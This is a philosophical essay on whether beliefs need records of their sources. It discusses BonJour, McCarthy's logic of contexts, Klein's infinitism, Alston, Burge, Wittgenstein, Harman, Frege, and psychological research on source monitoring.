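BonJour admits that nobody explicitly grasps all her own beliefs. He therefore presumes that Ana's largely tacit representation of her belief system is approximately correct. He would not need this presumption if he dropped the second step and let coherence justify beliefs whether or not anyone could tell that they cohered. But he thinks this would defeat the purpose of a coherence theory. If justification need not be accessible, a foundationalist can say more simply that reliable eyesight justifies Ana's belief about the leaf.

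BonJour cannot justify the presumption by appealing to coherence. Suppose Ana wonders whether she believes that the bridge is closed. She can check by recalling that she took the long way to work and advised a friend to do the same. BonJour allows that she can justify individual beliefs about her beliefs this way. But if she wonders whether her whole picture of her beliefs is accurate, she can only compare it with what she takes her beliefs to be, which is the same picture. BonJour concedes that a coherentist has no answer to a sceptic who doubts that the whole picture is accurate.

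Hauptli points out that even an accurate picture wouldn't show Ana that her beliefs cohere. A truth table for checking the consistency of 138 independent statements has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. He quotes Alvin Goldman, who cites Christopher Cherniak's estimate that a computer would need twenty billion years to check them all, even if it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton.

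BonJour defends the presumption by denying that it is a premise in anyone's reasoning. Ana cannot ask whether her beliefs are justified without already having some particular set of beliefs in mind, and the presumption describes, from the outside, what she does when she asks. Robert Fogelin replies that BonJour has simply assumed something, which is Agrippa's mode of hypothesis. Michael Williams argues that Ana's beliefs about her own beliefs cannot help to justify her beliefs about the world unless they are themselves justified. He thinks BonJour has shown at most that her beliefs are justified on the *assumption* that she is right about what they are. Hauptli thinks BonJour faces the dilemma he had posed for foundationalists, because the presumption needs justification if it has content and cannot provide justification if it has no content.

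BonJour is right that Ana need never think, "I am mostly right about what I believe." It is harder to deny that she uses the particular claims in her picture of her beliefs. She cannot see that her belief about rain coheres with her belief about the dark clouds unless she takes it that she believes there are dark clouds. That claim is about a belief, but it carries no attribution itself. BonJour says that such claims presumably come from something like introspection. Ana could add that attribution, but "Introspection tells me that I believe there are dark clouds" would be another belief that had to go into the picture. So the claims in her picture are unattributed, even though the presumption that they are mostly right need not be an unattributed claim. They resemble Neurath's outermost layer in that Ana can revise any of them, but she cannot suspend them all and still ask whether her beliefs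 cohere.

BonJour eventually gave up coherentism. In a reply to him, Haack (1997) noted that BonJour now granted that the theory "won't do", although he expected the correct view to contain "a major coherentist element". He later gave the problem of access as one of his reasons. If Ana can know what she believes without relying on coherence, then coherence is not the only source of justification, and if she can't, she has no way to tell whether her beliefs cohere. Haack was surprised that BonJour was wondering about an unusual kind of foundationalism that he had once considered no more plausible than the familiar kinds. The version he went on to defend starts with a person's direct awareness of her own conscious beliefs and experiences.

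## The view that the chain is endless and harmless

Neurath and BonJour both relied on some claims without attributing them to a source. If a critic asked where those claims came from, either of them would have to add another layer of attribution or decline to. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wanted computer programs that could always add another layer. In *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993), he proposed a logic in which every statement belongs to a context, and the statement assigning it to that context belongs to a further one. He wrote, "The regress is infinite, but we will show that it is harmless."

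### Truth in a context

McCarthy's basic formula is ist(c, p), which means that the proposition p is true in the context c. He declines to define "context" and gives examples instead:

c₀: ist(context-of("Sherlock Holmes stories"), "Holmes is a detective")

c₀: ist(context-of("U.S. legal history"), "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice")

A program that stored these two claims without their contexts might conclude that a detective had sat on the Supreme Court. The answers to other questions about Holmes also depend on the context. Holmes has one wife in legal history and none in the stories. The judge's mother had the maiden name Jackson, and that would be true even if everyone had forgotten it. The detective's mother has no maiden name in the stories, so there is none to discover.

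The "c₀" before each colon stands for an outer context in which McCarthy asserts the whole formula, so the formula is an attributed claim within that context.

A source can be a context too. In *Context Mereology*, Hayes (2007) lists stretches of time, believers, and information sources such as databases among the things c can stand for. For an information source, ist(c, p) means that the source is a provenance for p. Hayes points out that "true in" then has to become "asserted by". This matters because a newspaper can contain contradictions, whereas his axioms do not allow a contradiction to be true throughout a context. Anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so he doubts that a program using it could do much more with an inconsistent source than record its contents.

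### Entering and leaving a context

A program that has ist(c, p) may "enter" c, where it can write plain p and reason from it. If it infers q there, it may leave c and write ist(c, q). McCarthy compares this to making an assumption in a proof, deriving a result, and then stating that result as conditional on the assumption. But a context can include infinitely many assumptions, only some of them listed, and can also fix what words mean.

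Suppose a program enters the context of the Holmes stories, where Holmes is a detective and detectives look for clues. It infers that Holmes looks for clues. When it leaves, it has the claim that *in the stories* Holmes looks for clues, and it has concluded nothing about any real person. The program keeps track of which context it is in, so entering a context is not yet detachment. In an expanded version of the notes, McCarthy and Buvac compare entering and leaving a context to adding an item to a stack and removing it. The logic must always return the program to the context it came from.

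To use a claim outside its context, the program needs what McCarthy calls a lifting rule. In one of his examples, a wire in a microwave oven carries the signal 0 when the door is open:

ist(c_wire117(t), signal = 0) ≡ door-open(t)

If the signal is 0 at time 331, the program can conclude that the door was open then. This is detachment, because the conclusion doesn't mention the wire. The program can rely on the wire only because the outer context already contains the lifting rule. Other lifting rules let a claim pass by default from a specialized context to a more general one, unless something about the case is abnormal.

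### Transcending the outermost context

McCarthy also had to deal with sentences that the program believes without any qualification. He regards the program as always working inside an implicit outer context, c₀, and he treats an unqualified belief p as equivalent to ist(c₀, p). The program may infer ist(c₀, p) from p, and McCarthy calls this transcending c₀. If it does the same again, it gets a new outer context, c₋₁:

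p

ist(c₀, p)

ist(c₋₁, ist(c₀, p))

…

McCarthy says the chain can continue indefinitely. He also considers going beyond every finite step, so that the program could have sentences about the whole series, but he has no use for that.

He admits that adding layers would be pointless if it only produced more elaborate versions of the old sentences. The purpose is to let the program drop an assumption. People thought about weightlessness long before space travel, although everything in their experience fell. This was difficult, and Jules Verne wrongly supposed that travellers to the moon would feel a pull towards the earth until they passed a turning point, and then a pull towards the moon. A program that describes toy blocks as "on" and "above" one another may assume gravity without having any sentence about it. If it steps outside c₀, it can treat its old beliefs as true in c₀ and look for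 a more general description.

To transcend its old beliefs, the program must be able to refer to them as a whole. In *A Logical AI Approach to Context*, McCarthy (1996) says that anyone can "flatten" a set of sentences by rewriting them, at greater length, without contexts. But the program could not transcend the flattened set, because it would have no object to stand for the whole theory. He also says that there is no universal context, and that people and machines have to start with concepts of middling generality and work outwards and inwards.

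The philosopher W. V. O. Quine used the notion of an "eternal sentence", one that doesn't depend on context. McCarthy doubted that any language could express one, so he proposed sentences that are only *relatively* eternal. When a discussion involves several contexts, people can restate everything in a common context above them all, and somebody may later transcend that one too.

### Keeping the reasons in the outer sentence

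McCarthy also used contexts to keep track of reasons. When he drafted the notes, he believed that George Bush was president of the United States. His reasons were that the day's news had referred to Bush as president, and that Bush was unlikely to have died or become incapacitated since. Programs called truth maintenance systems already stored such reasons, but usually in a separate database and not as sentences. McCarthy proposed a database made up entirely of outer sentences, such as:

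believe(president(U.S.A.) = George.Bush, because …)

The dots stand for the reasons. When the program commits to reasoning with this belief, it enters an inner context that contains only the plain claim, president(U.S.A.) = George.Bush. Any further conclusion it draws there must acquire "a suitable pedigree" when the program leaves the context.

McCarthy doesn't specify how to work out that pedigree. Presumably it should include the reasons for every premise the program used. Suppose the program infers that Bush can veto a bill. The pedigree would cite both the news report and whatever source described the president's powers. If the news report turned out to be a hoax, the program could find and withdraw the conclusion about the veto. McCarthy thought a program would revise its beliefs badly if it looked only at plain sentences, but would automatically take the reasons into account if it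 revised the outer sentences instead.

People in Neurath's science also use claims about tables and birds without their tags, but he gives no procedure for removing a tag. McCarthy marks the point where the program removes the tag and requires the program to add a new one afterwards. His database still satisfies only something like the weak rule, because every stored sentence has the form "believe(p, because …)" but none has to give a reason for accepting that whole sentence.

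### Whether the regress is harmless

McCarthy's notes don't separately prove that the regress is harmless, but his account of transcending provides most of an argument. The program believes p first and can use it immediately. It adds ist(c₀, p) only when it has some use for the longer sentence, so it never has to complete an infinite series before it starts work, and a finite memory is enough. The rule that ruined Ana's notebook, by contrast, required her to have already written every tag.

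But this also means the chain has an end at any given moment. However many times the program has stepped outwards, it is working in some outermost context, and nothing encloses the sentences it holds there, so at every stage some claim is unqualified. It doesn't follow that any particular claim stays unqualified at every stage, just as the fact that everyone who counts stops at some number doesn't mean they all have to stop at the same one. In McCarthy's system, no claim has to stay unqualified permanently.

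McCarthy's view differs from that of Aristotle and Schlick, who thought that certain claims were suited by their nature to come last. It is hard to distinguish on this point from the view of the modest foundationalists, who also allow a person to hold a claim without a tag and question it later. Both views agree that the chain ends if it includes only what the program has stored, and "infinite" describes the steps the program could take next.

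The extra layers also add very little information about sources. As long as the program treats p and ist(c₀, p) as equivalent, the longer sentence adds nothing, because c₀ is whatever the program currently takes for granted. The layer becomes informative only when the program gives up the equivalence. For example, it might keep "in c₀, unsupported objects fall" but deny that they fall everywhere. It must then decide which of its other old beliefs to carry over, which McCarthy says depends on having suitable lifting rules. The program would hold those rules, unqualified, in its new outer context. It can revise any belief while relying on others, as Neurath's sailors rebuild their ship while at sea.

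McCarthy called the question of when and how a program should transcend its outer context "entirely an open subject". He thought ordinary first-order logic might be enough for a program that stayed in one outer context, but that a program that left it would need a changed logic with reflection principles, which connect a sentence with the claim that it is true, as in "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white." So the regress is clearly harmless to a program that never leaves its outer context, but McCarthy had not yet found the logic for a program that does.

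### Klein's endless reasons

Peter Klein's infinitism, a theory about reasons, makes a stronger claim because it requires that there really be a next reason. Klein (2006), in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning*, grants that people and animals know many things without reasons. He gives the examples that dogs, small children and security devices are good at detecting hands, and that he knows there was once a queen named Anne, although nobody need have reasoned their way to that. His theory is about the knowledge of adults who examine their beliefs and try to keep only those that deserve to be kept.

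Klein distinguishes a justified proposition from a justified belief. A proposition is justified for Ana if an endless series of reasons for it is available to her, each one supporting the one before and none repeating. She need not believe the proposition or have noticed the reasons. Dr Watson, for example, often overlooked evidence and so failed to believe propositions that it justified for him. Ana's belief is justified only if she has followed the series far enough to meet the demands of her situation. She can usually stop when the people asking her are satisfied, but the reason she stops at has no special status. In the middle of the twentieth century nobody had to defend the claim that they had never been on the moon, but it is easy to imagine circumstances in which someone would have to.

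Klein turns an argument much like BonJour's against basic beliefs into a dialogue between Fred, a foundationalist, and Sally, a sceptic:

1. Fred defends a belief with one reason after another until he reaches b, which he calls basic.
2. Sally asks why he may stop there. Fred says that b has some special property, F. It might be a report of his own sensations, for instance.
3. She asks whether claims with F are likely to be true. If Fred says that they aren't, or that the chances are even, it is irresponsible of him to rest his other beliefs on b.
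4. If he says that they are, he has given a reason for b, namely that b has F and that claims with F are likely to be true. The series has continued.

Klein also imagines a "Wednesday foundationalist", who treats every belief he acquires on a Wednesday as basic. Nobody holds this theory, because nobody thinks such beliefs are especially likely to be true. Klein concludes that real foundationalists choose F, the feature that makes a belief basic, because they think it is a sign of truth, so they have a further reason for their basic beliefs whether they admit it or not.

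The dialogue shows that Fred should have something to say once Sally asks, but not that his belief was unjustified before she asked. Alston's distinction between being justified in a belief and being justified in thinking that one is applies here. In a later chapter, *Infinitism*, Klein accepts the distinction for propositions but argues that once Fred has heard and understood the question, his right to go on believing b is at stake. Fumerton, in a chapter also titled *Infinitism*, replies that Klein may have explained what makes a belief defensible, but not what makes it justified. That seems right, as it did for Sellars's requirement. Sally can also repeat her question forever, but this doesn't guarantee that Fred will always have a new answer.

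### Where the justification comes from

Foundationalists object that inference can only pass justification along, so an endless series of reasons would have none to pass, like the endless chain of people borrowing sugar. Klein replies that giving a reason creates a kind of justification. When Ana cites a reason for her belief, the belief gains a kind of justification that the reason may still lack, because she has not yet supported that reason with another.

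A reviewer of Klein's chapter asked whether this works even if Ana formed the reason unreliably and has nothing to say in its favour. Klein says that her belief still gains some justification because she has found and cited a reason, though not enough for knowledge. This is hard to accept, because it implies that if Ana believes on a whim that the horoscope page is always right, she could gain a little justification for believing it will rain tomorrow by citing the horoscope.

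### Finite minds

The most common objection to infinitism is that people have finite minds. Aristotle said that nobody can get through an infinite series. In a modern version quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only God could have infinitely many beliefs, but surely God is not the only one with justified beliefs.

Klein answers that the reasons have to be available, but nobody has to go through them all. Suppose Ana believes that Helena is the capital of Montana and can't remember why. If challenged, she would look it up in the *World Almanac*, which lists Helena as the capital. On Klein's more generous standard, the proposition that the almanac is reliable and lists Helena is already available to her. He compares the proposition to money in her bank account, which is available if she has a legal way to withdraw it, even if she doesn't know it's there.

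But a bank account holds a finite sum, and Klein needs a supply of reasons that never runs out. The almanac gives Ana one more reason, and its record of accuracy may give her another. Critics have asked for an actual example of an endless chain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, nobody is ever asked for more than about ten reasons, so the chains that people produce in practice do not look like the beginnings of infinite ones.

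*Finite Minds*, a chapter in the collection *Themes from Klein*, argues that no human mind can satisfy Klein's condition. To keep lengthening a list of someone's beliefs, one must generally add new evidence, increasingly complex propositions, or increasingly similar ones. The chapter counts a reason as available only if the person already believes it or would come to believe it without new evidence. By that standard, the almanac's entry is not available to Ana until she looks it up. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether Ana already has a reason that she could get. She doesn't know what the almanac says before she opens it, though Klein's bank account analogy makes it sound as if she already has the reason.

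Infinitists have other replies. *Infinitism, finitude and normativity* defends Klein against newer forms of the objection by appealing to ordinary features of dispositions. For example, someone who has learned to add has, in a sense, the ability to add any two whole numbers, although she won't live long enough to add most of them. *Finite Minds and Open Minds*, also in *Themes from Klein*, gives up Klein's answer and treats justification as a trade-off between how many reasons people can handle and how precise they want their beliefs to be.

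### Chains that are too easy to make

An endless series of reasons is easy to construct if nobody asks where its members come from. The Internet Encyclopedia sets out a recipe for supporting any claim P:

Q & (Q → P)

R & (R → (Q & (Q → P)))

S & (S → (R & (R → (Q & (Q → P)))))

…

An endless series of reasons for P can begin with the line "Q is true, and if Q is true then P is true," which implies P. Each later line implies the line above it in the same way, and none repeats because the lines keep getting longer. But replacing P with not-P throughout gives an equally long series for the opposite conclusion, so the existence of an endless chain can't by itself justify a belief. Klein replies that the right conditions on when reasons are available to someone would prevent anyone from having both chains, except in paradoxical cases. Critics worry that those conditions, rather than the endless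 chain, would then provide the justification, and might provide it just as well for a finite chain.

McCarthy's layers are at least as easy to make. His program can put any belief, true or false, inside c₀ and then inside c₋₁. This is harmless because the layers are not meant to support the belief. Klein's reasons are meant to support it, so they would be worthless as support if they came automatically.

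Klein also allows that a belief's history may have a beginning. He takes no position on whether reasons are causes, and he is willing to grant that some beliefs are caused by something that is not a belief, such as a perception. A source tag records this history. Ana's reasons for trusting the newspaper might go on forever even though the forecast reached her in four steps from a weather balloon. People also stop giving reasons, which Klein explains by saying "We get tired. We have to eat." But he adds that if the circumstances called for another reason and none was available, Ana's belief would lose the justification it had gained. McCarthy's program, by contrast, can stop at p even if it has no further reason available.

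## The view that a sound belief needs no record of its source

Klein granted that dogs and small children know many things without having reasons for them. Other philosophers think adults often do too. On their view, Ana's belief that the bridge is closed can be sound even if she has forgotten who told her. Its soundness depends on how she formed it, and she can form a belief in a good way without keeping track of how she did. William Alston, Tyler Burge and Ludwig Wittgenstein reached versions of this view from different starting points, and Gilbert Harman added that people would be worse off if they did keep track.

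### Alston's two levels

The replies to Sellars and Klein relied on Alston's distinction between being justified in a belief and being justified in believing *that one is justified*. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* (1980), argues that philosophers often find a requirement for the second and then impose it on the first. One of his examples is an argument he bases on Sextus Empiricus:

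1. Ana is justified in believing p only if her belief satisfies a valid principle about what justifies beliefs.
2. So she must be justified in supposing that there is such a principle and that her belief satisfies it.
3. That supposition is another belief, so it must satisfy a valid principle too, and she must be justified in supposing that it does. The series either circles back or never ends.

Alston objects that the second step doesn't follow from the first. The first step requires only that a valid principle exists and applies to Ana's belief, even if she has never thought about principles. She needs to be justified in supposing that there is such a principle only if she is to be justified in believing that she is justified. Even then, it is enough that some valid principle applies to *that* belief. "The regress never gets started," he writes. Against a different sceptical argument, he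 points out that whether a meal nourishes someone depends on what it is made of, not on whether she knows that it isn't cardboard.

The same reasoning applies to records. Suppose Ana's belief about the bridge is sound only if it came from a reliable source. It doesn't follow that she must have a record of that, so she doesn't need the strong rule to make her beliefs sound.

Alston gives two examples of knowledge without any view about sources. His dog has no concept of evidence, but it knows a walk is coming because it sees him getting out the chain. A man may simply assume, correctly, that his local newspaper is reliable about local news, and Alston sees no reason why he should fail to learn from it what has been happening in town.

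The newspaper reader, however, knows that the newspaper reported the events and lacks only a justified belief that it is reliable. Alston requires more of someone who hears people report what they see or feel. He says that this hearer must be justified in supposing that the speaker made the claim, knows the language and is in a normal condition, because the hearer's access to the fact depends on the speaker's. It isn't obvious why Alston requires less of the newspaper reader. His distinction therefore removes the regress more clearly for what Ana sees than for what she is told.

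Another worry is that Ana cannot use the distinction to find out whether she is justified. *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* objects that rationalists who escape the sceptic this way become fideists, people whose commitments rest on faith. The complaint is serious if people must justify all their commitments, but Alston rejects that demand. He also says that a person can be justified without being able to show it, so the sceptic can win the argument without making Ana's belief less sound.

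### Burge and the dispute over testimony

David Hume, in his essay on miracles (1748), argued that people have reason to trust testimony only because they have observed that it usually agrees with the facts, so a hearer needs evidence about testifiers. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of observation and inference. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid replied that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, and that children could learn very little if they waited for evidence first.

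Burge took Reid's side in *Content Preservation* (1993). According to his Acceptance Principle, a person is entitled to accept something she understands and someone presents to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. By "entitlement", Burge means a right to hold a belief even without having a reason for it. Ana can have this right without being able to state the principle.

Burge starts from the role of memory in long proofs. At step 40, a mathematician has to remember a result from step 3 to use it. Burge denies that "my memory is reliable" is one of her premises. If it were, every long proof would rest partly on an empirical claim about the mathematician's brain. Her memory only keeps the earlier result and her justification for it available. Burge thinks understanding what someone says works in much the same way. *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* (1998)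 describes him as holding that these processes preserve beliefs without justifying them, and that the justification doesn't depend on how reliable the processes are.

Preserving a belief helps only if Ana was entitled to accept it in the first place. Burge argues that a message she can understand appears to come from a rational source, and that reason has the function of presenting truths. He concludes that she may by default accept an intelligible message presented as true. But people often lie for good reasons of their own. Burge can say that lying departs from the function of reason and needs a special explanation. A follower of Hume will answer that only observation can show how often people depart from it.

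Hume's demand is hard to meet. Ana can check a forecast by looking out of the window, but to check the date of a battle she has to consult another book. She has verified only a tiny part of what people have told her, and much of her evidence about who is reliable is itself testimony. A reductionist might ask only for signs that the particular speaker is honest and well placed to know. An adult usually has such signs, so the two sides will seldom disagree about whether she should accept a claim. Burge's view is much more plausible for a four-year-old, who learns from what people tell her despite having almost no evidence that they are reliable.

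Burge thinks sources matter. For Ana to *know* something because a friend told her, the friend must know it too, and so must anyone the friend relied on. Ana doesn't need a record of this chain. But her entitlement to believe the claim lasts only until she has stronger reasons against it. If she finds out that a colleague makes things up, she has such a reason against everything he told her. So on Burge's view, Ana doesn't need a source tag to accept a claim, but she may well need one to withdraw it, as she did when the newspaper printed the wrong weather page.

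### Wittgenstein's hinges

A child hears that someone climbed a certain mountain many years ago. She takes it for granted that the mountain was there at the time, though nobody told her so and she never wondered about it. She won't learn until much later that some informants are unreliable. The example comes from *On Certainty* (1969), a set of notes that Wittgenstein wrote in the last year and a half of his life and never revised. He was responding to G. E. Moore, who claimed to know for certain that he had a hand and that the earth had existed long before his birth.

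Wittgenstein agrees that people don't normally doubt such things, but he objects to Moore's word "know". If Ana says that she knows something, others can ask how, and a good answer cites something more certain than the claim. She has nothing more certain to cite for having two hands. If she looked for them and didn't see them, she might just as well doubt her eyes. Wittgenstein compares these propositions to the hinges of a door, which must stay put if the door is to turn. A historian who dates a charter takes it for granted that the earth existed in the Middle Ages. She can't use the charter as evidence for this, because she already assumes it when she treats the charter as medieval. Wright (2004), in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, likewise takes hinges to be propositions that people presuppose in gathering evidence and that the evidence therefore doesn't support.

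This is why Wittgenstein writes, "At the foundation of well-founded belief lies belief that is not founded." He does not think these hinges are self-evident either. In a remark quoted in TheCollector's *Wittgenstein on Certainty*, he says such a belief is "held fast by what lies around it". Aristotle's first premises were better known than anything derived from them, whereas a hinge stays fixed because people who gave it up would have to change so much else that they say and do.

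Hinges can also change. Wittgenstein compares them to the bank of a river, which is partly hard rock and partly sand that the water carries away. One of his examples, which Klein also uses, is "I have never been on the moon", and a few people can no longer truthfully say this. *Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty* finds such remarks hard to reconcile with another strand of the notes, which they may even undermine. *Wittgenstein on Hinges* expresses doubt that Wittgenstein was a "hinge epistemologist".

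Philosophers who do take the idea from him have developed it in two directions. Moyal-Sharrock argues in *Animal in Epistemology* that hinges cannot be beliefs in propositions, because that would lead to an infinite regress. They are unreflective ways of acting, which look like beliefs only once a philosopher has put them into words. Ana shows by walking across the floor that she takes it to be solid. On this reading the chain of sources ends in something that isn't a claim, much as McCarthy's program could assume gravity without having a sentence about it. This works for Ana, but her notebook contains only what she has put into words, and as soon as she writes "The floor is solid", it has another untagged line.

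In *Warrant for Nothing*, Wright (2004) still treats hinges as propositions and argues that people can have a warrant for them that isn't evidence. Roughly, Ana is entitled to trust a presupposition of her inquiry if she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that were no more secure, and so on without limit. He uses the regress of reasons to explain why it is reasonable to stop looking for further justification. But this shows at most that Ana can't do better than trust the presupposition. It gives her no reason to think the presupposition is likely to be true, and Wittgenstein would probably not have wanted one.

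### Harman on clutter

In *Change in View* (1986), Harman compares two theories of how people should revise their beliefs. His "foundations theory" requires them to keep track of their original justifications and to abandon any belief for which they no longer have an adequate one. This is stricter than the foundationalism of Pryor or Huemer, which doesn't require people to keep track. His "coherence theory" lets people keep a belief unless they positively believe that their reasons for it were no good. Since people have forgotten most of their reasons, the foundations theory would require them to abandon most of what they believe.

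Harman also argues that people shouldn't try to remember the sources of their beliefs. His principle is that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities" (quoted in Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota 2022, *In Defense of Clutter*). He uses it against both record-keeping and the idea that people ought to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. A person who followed the foundations theory would have to store a vast number of old perceptions, along with every intermediate step from each of them to her current beliefs. Harman (1984) explains in *Logic and Reasoning* that only explicit beliefs cause clutter. Ana's implicit belief that 1,001 is greater than 1,000 takes up no room, but a stored source tag does because it is explicit.

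Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, quotes Peter Gärdenfors making a similar argument, that keeping track of sources takes an extreme amount of effort and people seldom have to withdraw a justification anyway.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, replies that keeping track of reasons is hard only for creatures with memories like ours, and that a programmer can easily make a computer do it. He adds that Harman's alternative, the coherence theory, may be harder to follow because it asks people to compare how well whole systems of belief hang together. On one plausible way of measuring coherence, this is at least as hard as calculating how likely a large network is to stay connected when its links can fail, a problem for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The difficulty of keeping records therefore doesn't favour Harman's theory in general,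 although it does explain why people rarely keep full ones.

Harman's choice also leaves out a third theory. Feldman (1989) writes in his *Review of Change in View* that he no longer knew why he had first come to believe that Mario Cuomo was governor of New York. But he knew that his beliefs about prominent politicians were generally right, and that nobody had recently corrected him when he mentioned the governor. He had lost one justification and gained another. He thinks he would be unjustified in believing that next Sunday would be sunny if he had neither a forecast nor any such general reason. Harman's principle would apparently let him keep that belief, as long as he didn't think his original reasons were bad.

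Feldman's account seems the most accurate of the three. It explains why Ana can trust most of what she remembers without tags. But the replacement reason is very general. If a newspaper Feldman used to read turned out to have invented its political coverage, "my beliefs about politicians are generally right" would not help him find the beliefs that came from it.

### What people remember about sources

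Psychologists have studied both how people lose track of sources and what happens when someone discredits the evidence for a belief. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard (1975) showed people 25 pairs of suicide notes and asked them to pick the genuine note in each pair. Participants were told that they had got 24, 17 or 10 right, regardless of their answers. The experimenter then explained that the scores were fake and had been fixed in advance. When participants afterwards estimated how many they had really got right, those who had been told 24 still gave higher estimates than those who had been told 10, and they also rated their ability higher.

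In a second experiment, observers who watched both the test and the debriefing kept false impressions of the participants too. When the experimenter also explained how such impressions tend to persist, the participants' false beliefs about themselves mostly went away.

According to Doyle, Harman took experiments of this kind to show that people do not keep track of which beliefs support which, and so can't tell when new evidence has undermined one of them. But the participants knew where the score came from, because the experimenter had just reminded them. A better explanation is that they had already drawn conclusions from it. A woman who heard that she got 24 right might have decided that she was good at reading people and remembered times when she had been. The debriefing discredited the score but not these memories. She would still have had a record of the score's source, but no record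 that her opinion of herself depended on the score. A few participants may instead have suspected that the debriefing was the lie, though this is less likely.

In the review *Source Monitoring*, Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay (1993) conclude that people usually work out where a memory came from when they need to know, using features of the memory, rather than retrieving a stored label. Vivid sights and sounds suggest something they saw or heard, and traces of mental effort suggest something they imagined or reasoned out. Sources that leave similar memories are therefore easy to confuse. If this is right, "I read it in the newspaper" is often something Ana infers when she needs the source, not a record she stored with the forecast.

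Larry Jacoby and colleagues (1989), in *Becoming Famous Overnight*, showed how such mistakes lead to false beliefs. People read a list of names, knowing that none belonged to anyone famous. The list did not mislead them when they were asked to pick out famous names straight away. A day later, they were more likely to call a name from the list famous than an equally obscure name they had not seen. The name still seemed familiar, but they no longer remembered that the list was the only reason.

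In ordinary life the damage is often modest. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*. On average, corrections did not fully remove the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was small (a correlation of about 0.05 in size). Corrections worked less well if they came after a delay or if people had first heard the misinformation from a credible source.

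These findings support Harman's description of how people think and fit Gärdenfors's point that most beliefs never need to be traced. They give less support to the advice not to keep track, because the people in Jacoby's experiment would have done better if they had remembered the list. A tag helps mainly in the few cases where a source turns out to be bad, and nobody can tell in advance which sources those will be. *Belief Revision* argues on more general grounds that a proper account of how to revise beliefs has to consult the arguments behind them.

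### Norman the clairvoyant

The best-known objection to justification without access to sources is BonJour's example of Norman. Under certain conditions, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. He has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. If a reliable origin is enough to justify a belief, Norman's belief is justified. BonJour thinks it is irrational, because from Norman's point of view its truth is an accident.

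The example appeals to internalists. Like BonJour in his coherence theory, they require the believer to have access to whatever justifies her belief, at least on one definition that Feldman and Conee quote in *Internalism Defended*. Alston can reply that BonJour has confused two levels. Norman isn't justified in thinking that he is justified, and readers may be mistaking this for a fault in his belief about the President. The reply is awkward, though, because many people who understand the distinction still think Norman shouldn't believe what he does.

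Alvin Goldman agrees with them but explains the case differently. He defends reliabilism, the theory that reliable origins justify beliefs. He thinks Norman ought to have reasoned that if he were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed some sign of it by now. Since he has noticed none, he has a reason to distrust his belief. Other reliabilists require that a faculty do what evolution or a designer made it to do. Ana's eyes meet this requirement, but BonJour's story gives Norman's clairvoyance no such history. Goldman's reply is more convincing because it appeals to something Norman could have worked out for himself. But it concedes part of BonJour's point, since it makes the justification of Norman's belief depend on what he has reason to think about his own powers.

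None of this shows that Norman needed a record of his source. A note crediting his belief to clairvoyance would be accurate, but it would help him no more than a tag naming the horoscope page helps Ana. If he had instead checked fifty of these hunches against the news and found them all correct, most of the objection would disappear, even if he had no idea what produced them. Ana is in much the same position when she can't remember where she learned the capital of Montana but knows that her memory for capitals is good. But to build this track record, Norman has to tell his hunches apart from his other beliefs, which requires at least a rough source tag.

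## Whether “a source says that p” can do the work of p

Norman's hunches would have been worth more if he had kept track of them. A more cautious person might keep track of everything and hold only attributed claims. She would never think "It will rain", only "The newspaper says that it will rain." Neurath and McCarthy came closest to recommending this, but Neurath's scientists still believed in tables, and McCarthy's program had to enter an inner context and reason from the plain claim. Whether anyone could do without plain claims altogether depends on the difference between holding a claim and merely having it in mind.

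### Frege's judgement stroke

Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, gave this difference its own notation in 1879. In the work that opens *Translations from the Philosophical Writings of Gottlob Frege* (Frege 1952), a horizontal line in front of a sentence presents its content for consideration. A short vertical line at the left end, the judgement stroke, shows that the writer accepts the content as true:

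— unlike magnetic poles attract one another

⊢ unlike magnetic poles attract one another

The first line only presents the idea, and the reader can work out what would follow from it. The second line is a judgement. The vertical stroke applies to everything on its right as a whole, so in a nested record only the outermost claim has the stroke. If Ana writes ⊢ in front of "The newspaper says that the weather service says that it will rain", she judges that the newspaper says this. She makes no judgement about what the weather service said or whether it will rain.

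At first Frege thought that ordinary words could do the same job. He imagined a language in which people said "The violent death of Archimedes at the capture of Syracuse is a fact", and he took his stroke to mean "is a fact". He later gave this up. Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, shows what is wrong with it by putting such phrases into "if" clauses:

1. It is true that it will rain.
2. If it is true that it will rain, the match is off.
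3. So the match is off.

The argument works only if "it is true that it will rain" means the same in both premises. The speaker asserts those words in the first premise but not in the second, so asserting them cannot be part of what they mean. Geach uses the name "the Frege point" for the principle that a thought can have the same content whether or not anyone asserts it. Frege writes in a 1906 fragment in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic* that "It is true that 2 is prime" means no more than "2 is prime".

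"I hold that" fails the same test. Ana can say, "If I hold that it will rain, Ben will laugh at me," without holding any view about the weather. Geach used a similar example against J. L. Austin, who thought that "I know that p" gives the hearer a guarantee rather than describing the speaker. "I know Smith's Vermeer is a forgery" can be a premise in an argument, and the same words can follow "if" in another premise. Geach complained that Austin never explained how a guarantee could be a premise.

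He allows some exceptions. "The newspaper has pointed out that it will rain" makes two assertions, one about the newspaper and one about the weather, and putting "if" in front doesn't cancel the second. Similarly, anyone who says that Ben is under the illusion that it will rain asserts that it won't. If Ana used verbs like these as source tags, she would be making unattributed claims about the weather while seeming only to report what others thought. Still, a sentence with one of these verbs asserts nothing until someone uses it to make an assertion. A novelist could give the same sentence to a character, and could even print Frege's stroke in front of it.

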